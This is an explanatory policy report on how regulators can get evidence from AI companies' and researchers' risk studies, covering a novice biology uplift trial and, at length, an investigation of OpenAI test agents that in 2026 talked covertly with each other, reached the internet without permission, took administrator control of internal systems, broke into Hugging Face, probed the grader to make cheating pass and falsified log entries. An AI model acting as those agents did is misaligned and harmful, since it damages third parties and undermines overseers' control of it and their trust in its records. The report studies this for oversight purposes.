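# Sharing data from company and academic AI risk studies with regulators

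## What regulators need to know and who holds it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments worry that these models could help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or could act in ways their makers never intended. To decide what to require of the companies, governments need evidence about what the models can do and whether the companies' precautions work. Most of that evidence comes from the companies or from outsiders they give access to.

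### Who produces the evidence

Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, test them before release and publish some of the results in a "system card" released with the model. They also invite third-party evaluators, outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, to run their own tests. University researchers study the models too, mostly through the products that everyone else uses. Governments have set up testing institutes, notably Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

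Outside evaluators have limited access and little time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more worked under confidential contracts whose terms regulators rarely saw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims rely "entirely" on company-produced evaluations or company-selected assessors. This is slightly overstated because government institutes also test models, but Brundage and colleagues found that companies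 took part in outside testing only by choice.

A regulator, such as the European Commission under the EU's AI Act, can make or enforce rules, while a testing institute can only examine and advise. For example, in November 2026 CAISSI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comment on draft best practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These practices are not binding. Advice can still work. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, although the developers could have chosen not to.

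According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a government body that wants to make good use of company data needs secure handling of information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. An institute may have the competence but not the authority, and a regulator with the authority can easily lack the competence, because governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models.

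### What the developers know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows much more than the other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons.

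Training data matter because they shape what a model can do. Researchers have shown, for example, that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so a regulator who knew what data a company used would have an early clue to what the model might be able to do. Internal test results cover both public products and the more capable systems that leading companies run but do not sell.

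Usage logs, the records of what people ask a model and what it answers, are the hardest data to replace because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) predict real behaviour poorly. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models' benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models, so someone who saw only the scores would have missed the problem.

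Incident records are incomplete even where the incident was public. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the causes, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Public databases cannot fill the gap. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database has more than 2,000 reports of tangible harms from released systems but leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

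Even with full access to a developer's files, a regulator would share the developer's uncertainty about its models. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change month by month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and legislation takes years. A government may therefore lock in a bad rule by acting early or leave people exposed to harm by waiting, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

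Rules written early go out of date. Some regulators decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which the training total does not count. Waiting for firmer evidence also has drawbacks, and several developers faced this dilemma in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models without a firm answer. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reported that once-hypothetical risks had been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission.

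In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged him to reject it because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass-casualty harms. Casper and colleagues respond that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests made similar demands, calling for more research for decades while the harm continued. They also argue that the evidence on AI is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

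The tobacco comparison proves less than it seems to, since an argument can be right even if a cigarette company once used it. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against lumping together everyone who asks for evidence. Their better argument rests on the difference between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in food law. A process rule governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements to register models, report incidents, and commission independent risk assessments.

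One objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic outside audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so the objection is weak for the largest companies, at least for audits of that depth. The other objection is that information gathered today will justify tougher rules tomorrow. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but reply that this would happen only because somebody found the information persuasive. That seems right as an argument about democracy, but it gives a company no reason to volunteer the information.

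The two camps have since moved closer. After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had been first author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticised for its vague call for evidence. The report counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm, and it recommends policies that generate more evidence. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes that approach. The camps still disagree about how much a government must know before it imposes a substantive rule.

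### What each decision requires

That depends on the decision. A regulator of AI has roughly four to take, and they call for different records.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Where that evidence usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold for which models a rule covers | Training computation, number of users and measured capability, for many models | Each developer has its own figures |
| Require a safeguard | Test results with the safeguard on and off; how often users get around it | The developer's internal tests and usage logs |
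| Delay a release | Tests of the version about to go out, finished before the launch date | The developer, and any outsider it has admitted |
| Investigate an incident | Logs, internal messages and staff accounts from the time | The developer, for as long as it keeps them |

Companies could give governments some of this evidence before a model exists. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies report in advance how long a training run will last, how much computation and data it will use, and how capable they expect the model to be. A government can check these figures against one another because scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it, imply roughly how they should fit together. If a company plans a very large run but predicts a modestly capable model, the government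 should ask why. The check is useful but limited, because a company could falsify all the figures consistently and because much recent improvement comes from work done after the initial training.

### Five levels of sharing

A company can share its evidence at five levels: a bare claim, a summary, methods with results, underlying data, and direct access to the system. An invented example shows what a regulator can check at each level. A developer is about to release a model, and the regulator wants to know whether the model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer has run an uplift study in which 40 novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the dangerous one. Half could use the model, and the other half had only internet search.

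If a company states that its model gives novices no meaningful help but shares no evidence, the regulator can check the claim only against the company's earlier statements. It can also hold the company to the claim if it later proves false.

For a summary, the company adds a paragraph to the system card reporting that it ran a controlled study and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The regulator now knows that the company says it ran a test, that the test addressed the right question, and whether the reported result fits the company's published safety policy. It still doesn't know whether the test was any good. Brundage and colleagues found that real system cards often omit the method, and sometimes even the name of the outside evaluator.

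The summary reads differently alongside the methods and results. Six of the 20 people with the model succeeded, against three of the 20 without it. The success rate was twice as high with the model, but the difference is not statistically significant because the groups are tiny. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 45 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The summary was therefore true but close to worthless as reassurance. A regulator who sees the design can say so and ask for a larger study or have someone else repeat this one.

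Underlying data are the records used to calculate the totals, here each participant's score and conversations with the model. The regulator's staff can use them to redo the arithmetic and look for participants whom the company dropped from the analysis. If the conversations show that the model refused to help eight of the 20 participants, the study reveals little about how much the model would help someone who knows how to get around its refusals. In real audits, Brundage and colleagues expect reviewers who examine internal records and rerun a sample of the company's tests to catch cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but these reviewers would miss problems outside the sample.

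Too much data can also hinder a regulator, because transcripts are useful only if the agency has staff to read them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on US AI policy, describes a danger of "information capture", in which regulated parties gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

Direct access lets the regulator, or more likely a testing institute on its behalf, test the model itself. In the example, testers would ask for a version with the refusals switched off and see whether it can coach a novice past the step where most participants failed. The simplest form is black-box access, in which testers send questions and read answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*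 (2024) argues that testers also need white-box access, meaning access to the model's inner workings, and background information about the system, because questions alone seldom turn up rare failures.

Even with direct access, outsiders have to trust much of what a company tells them. Brundage and colleagues write that in a basic audit of a few weeks, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment, such as an undisclosed second model. Ruling out concealment would require continuous monitoring of the company's computers, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026.

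A regulator does not always need the deepest level of access. For setting a threshold, comparable methods and results from every developer are more useful than one company's transcripts. Deciding to delay a release does require direct access, for more than a week. An investigator needs the logs and internal messages above all, because questioning a model cannot establish what its developer knew or when.

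## Which studies help a regulator, tested on a biology trial

The invented uplift study above has a real counterpart nearly four times as large. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to test whether AI would help them with the steps of making a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI made no significant difference. They describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. It was also careful, so other good studies would share most of its shortcomings as evidence for a regulator.

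### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use it along with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so a poor result could not be due to those filters.

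Participants worked alone on five tasks. The warm-up was measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, joining DNA fragments into two specified rings called plasmids, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones.

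Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the sessions began, so they could not choose a more flattering measure afterwards. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

Few people in either group completed the harder tasks. The last column of the table gives the difference between the groups and its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data.

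| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
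| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

### What the trial could have missed

Four people in the AI group finished all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this.

If 12 people in the AI group had succeeded instead of four, their success rate would have been 16 per cent, more than twice the other group's 7 per cent. The test that Hong and colleagues used would still have found "no significant difference", because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, and the usual cut-off is 5 per cent. The AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant.

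A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With about 75 people in each group, they would have detected a gap that wide nine times in ten. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected. Given the success rate they actually saw, they estimated that the trial had about 36 per cent power if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Its power was 73 per cent if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 per cent. A trial of this size would therefore miss the smaller effect nearly two times in three. Detecting that effect nine times in ten would take well over 400 people in each group.

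The trial was big enough to rule out a very large effect. The researchers had planned for a gap of more than 20 points, but the interval in the first row of the table goes up to only about 7. Regardless of how the groups compare, 73 of the 77 people with unfiltered AI failed.

I think the secondary results most likely reflect a small real benefit from AI. The AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers later divided the tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the fourth. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant (80 per cent against 63 per cent). But the researchers tested each task separately without correcting for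 the number of tests, which makes a fluke more likely. When they pooled all five tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

In February 2026 a regulator could therefore have concluded that mid-2025 models were not letting many beginners do this work within eight weeks. It could not have determined whether the filters were necessary or worked, because no group used the models with the filters on. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, dangerous viruses, obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

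### Who paid, who helped and what came out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded the study along with two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help designing and running the study.

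Two seats out of ten do not amount to control, so the trial counts as independent, but barely. Its result was convenient for the companies, though advance registration and blind grading would have made it hard to bias. A greater weakness is that such a study depends on the companies' goodwill. Ordinary customers cannot switch off a model's safety classifiers, so the companies presumably had to agree to this, and they could refuse next time.

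The published paper links to the registration documents, the analysis plan and the code. Its data statement does not list participants' individual results or their conversations with the models. A team has good reasons not to post conversations about virus production online, but those reasons do not prevent it from showing the conversations to a regulator in private.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations and the participants' notebooks on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA task, the only one in which the AI group had done worse. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right DNA fragments, but only 12 completed the task. That suggested most of them had failed at the lab work because they lacked practical skill.

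The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, including wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The figure for an average beginner may be lower, since people who chose well may also have been better at bench work.

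This changes the policy conclusion, because a lack of manual skill would protect against misuse for years, while bad advice protects only until a better model is available. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often got DNA sequences wrong, but nobody could have worked out from their published totals how much these errors mattered. Hong and colleagues thank two of the reanalysis's four authors in the original paper, so the reanalysis team probably got access to the data through working relationships, which a regulator could not count on.

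### Six months behind the models

The last laboratory session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months later. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). Participants received two of them partway through, one only four days before the end. By the time the paper came out, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which was in the trial.

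According to METR, developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so no trial of this kind could inform a decision to delay the release. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests done on each model can be trusted. This would work only where a company can undo a release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

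Money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff, whom METR considers the scarcer resource. The trial took four people more than a year but cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions.

Newer evidence is mixed, so it is unclear what a regulator should now conclude from the trial's result. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, found in June that leading models matched or beat human experts. In the same work, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully, which suggests that a beginner's lack of manual skill may not always be the limit. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of planning for DNA assembly, reports that its best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable laboratory protocol only 27 per cent of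 the time. Neither test put a beginner in a laboratory with a 2026 model, so neither can replace a repeat of the trial.

### Four tests of a useful study

The case suggests four things to check in any study: whether it is relevant to a decision, whether it is independent, whether it allows comparison across companies, and whether it arrives in time. The trial was independent but did not arrive in time.

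A study bears on a decision if a different result would lead to a different action. Parry, Williams and colleagues provide some evidence about this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the trial's results were out, they surveyed 77 people, some with strong forecasting records and others with expertise in biosecurity or virology. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, although more respondents kept their estimate than lowered it. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they put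 the risk at 0.7 per cent.

The trial was modestly relevant to judging risk. It would have been more useful if a regulator had announced beforehand what result would lead it to require a safeguard, because without that each side can interpret the outcome as it likes.

The trial does not allow comparison across companies, because participants could switch freely between the three companies' models. OpenAI's models produced about 42 per cent of the text, Google's 33 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent. If the AI group had done much better, a regulator would not have known whose model was responsible. Using a separate group for each company would solve this, but each group would need to be at least as large as the one in this trial, which was already too small.

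The same tests apply to other kinds of study. The ratings below are rough, and a particular study can do better or worse than the rating for its kind.

| Kind of study | Bears on a decision | Independent | Comparable across companies | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Yes, if the tasks resemble the feared misuse | Often, with company help | Only with a group for each model | No, it takes months or more |
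| Capability measurement | Partly, since scores may not carry over to real tasks | Varies; companies run many themselves | Yes, under identical conditions | Yes |
| Investigation of an event | Yes, especially for enforcement | Depends on who controls access and publication | No | Only after the event |
| Study of real-world use | Yes, for harms already under way | Rarely, because companies hold the logs | Rarely | Potentially continuous |
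| Review of company safety practices | Yes, for checking promises | Depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer | Yes, against a common standard | Within weeks or months |

Capability measurements are quick and allow comparison, which is why developers and governments rely on them. They are weaker at showing whether a high score means a real danger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A regulator with only that study would have expected a large effect in the laboratory too. Capability measurements also vary in independence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a 100-task benchmark that the company built and used to test its own models. Even scores on a shared benchmark can be hard to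 compare. *ABC-Bench* leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, so two companies' scores may be based on different questions.

An investigation, such as METR's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents, can explain one failure in depth but cannot rank companies. A review of practices can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but a company may fully comply with a weak policy. No single kind of study passes all four tests, so a regulator needs a mixture. It can use the fast measurements to decide where to look and the slow experiments to judge how far to trust those measurements.

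### What researchers study

Researchers produce much more of some kinds of study than others. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined what five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from a public database and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes risks in products already on the market, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

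Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers and 6 per cent of the academic ones dealt with these risks. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this to commercial incentives, since a company gains little from publicising the harm its product does. That cannot be the whole explanation, because universities have no product to protect and their share was barely higher. Another explanation in the paper, that outsiders cannot get the usage data, fits the universities better.

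Counting papers is a crude measure. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and an AI model can put a paper in the wrong category. The count excludes system cards and cannot include research that companies don't publish. It gives a short note the same weight as an eight-week trial. It also covers only 11 institutions, none of them government institutes or nonprofits, so the Active Site trial would not have counted even if it had come out in time.

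## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face could see the damage to its servers, but only OpenAI had records of what the agents had been doing and why. Over the next four months, OpenAI published a partial account of the incident, let METR examine some of the records, and gave information to state investigators who had the power to require it.

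### Warnings inside the company

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training started leaving notes for one another on an internal system in May, although the company meant to keep them apart. Some also reached the internet without permission. A team inside OpenAI noticed this in late May. On 27 June a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the internal system had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they had found, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

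The leaders responsible for that response did not realize that agents had been using the system to communicate, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. If a regulator had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether the agents were under control, they might have given an honest but wrong answer.

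The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They set up a new message board, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data.

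### How the news came out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before either company knew whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. A separate alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover on 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) told the public a day later, and further details came out in stages.

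| Date (2026) | What became public | Who disclosed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own investigation |
| 21 July | The models were OpenAI's | OpenAI | Its own decision |
| 28 July | They had also entered four accounts on other services | OpenAI | Its own decision |
| Early August | Agents had used message boards since May and had broken into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, at a security conference | Its own decision |
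| 26 August | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July | OpenAI | Its own decision |
| 26 August | About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack | METR | An agreement with OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control, according to the state | California's attorney general | A state investigation |

In July and August the press mostly asked for information and passed it on. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Members of Congress could read whatever the companies and METR published, but to learn more they would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony.

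### METR's terms

In late July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

The team consisted of two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The team took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed to read the records.

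The agreement listed seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and METR found that the impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because outside researchers had created the test.

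The agreement excluded several questions that METR had proposed. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or how the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigation therefore covered the agents' conduct but not the company's, although a regulator can act only against the company.

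Within those limits, the investigators had extensive access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. However, they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run new experiments on the model behind roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

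At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like that can mislead even if nobody intends it to. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, covering agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any regulator that receives a company's selection of records could run a similar check, though this one was limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

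### What METR found

METR put the number of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had found the message board. Before METR published, people had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents divided up work, gave one another assignments and persuaded some to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

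METR also revised the explanation in OpenAI's first statement, which described models trying to steal the test's answers. METR used an AI model to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting closely, and they thought the two motives often overlapped. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have solved the problem, because the agents were looking for a way to make cheating pass as success. That would undermine the test scores that developers and regulators rely on.

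Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials and seemed intended to fool the grader rather than people. Falsified entries still complicate any future inquiry, because investigators normally treat logs as the most reliable evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it. METR thought it unlikely they had, but could not rule it out.

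Another weakness was the investigators' heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They used it because most transcripts were too long for three people to read. It made errors that they sometimes missed for a while, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The headline numbers are probably sound because they come largely from counting records, but the accounts of motive deserve less confidence.

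### How independent it was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. This statement helps readers judge the redactions without seeing them.

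The company's influence went beyond redaction. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with developers. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator should assume that the same pressure exists in similar investigations where the investigators don't mention it.

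A study can be called independent if the company does not control its design, analysis or publication. METR's work met this standard only for analysis, because OpenAI had a large say in the design and a partial veto over publication.

OpenAI's report received less outside scrutiny. METR did not see it before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it. This matters for OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running on the tests in question. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its check was not independent.

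### State officials step in

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, did not need OpenAI's consent. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in late August. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although OpenAI had already explained that the model was an internal prototype. This may only have been loose wording, but whether a model was on the market affects which laws apply.

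California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because it covers a loss of control only when someone is killed or injured. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers to open an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. In 2025, he had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding security agreement that required an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

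### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no further details. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

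Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

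Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and nobody can judge whether these three did without seeing the policy and the messages. The dismissals affect later inquiries whichever account is right. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled the records, and an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on what its staff may share. METR continued its work on the company after the dismissals, and later in October it published a review of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

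### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company deceived the public about its safety practices and that the way it develops models is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with a whole community's rights. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. That penalty is trivial for a company of this size unless the court counts a great many violations, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more.

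*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public had not heard about roughly two thirds of them. This is one side's allegation, and the total may include minor episodes. METR could not have supplied the figure because its agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern.

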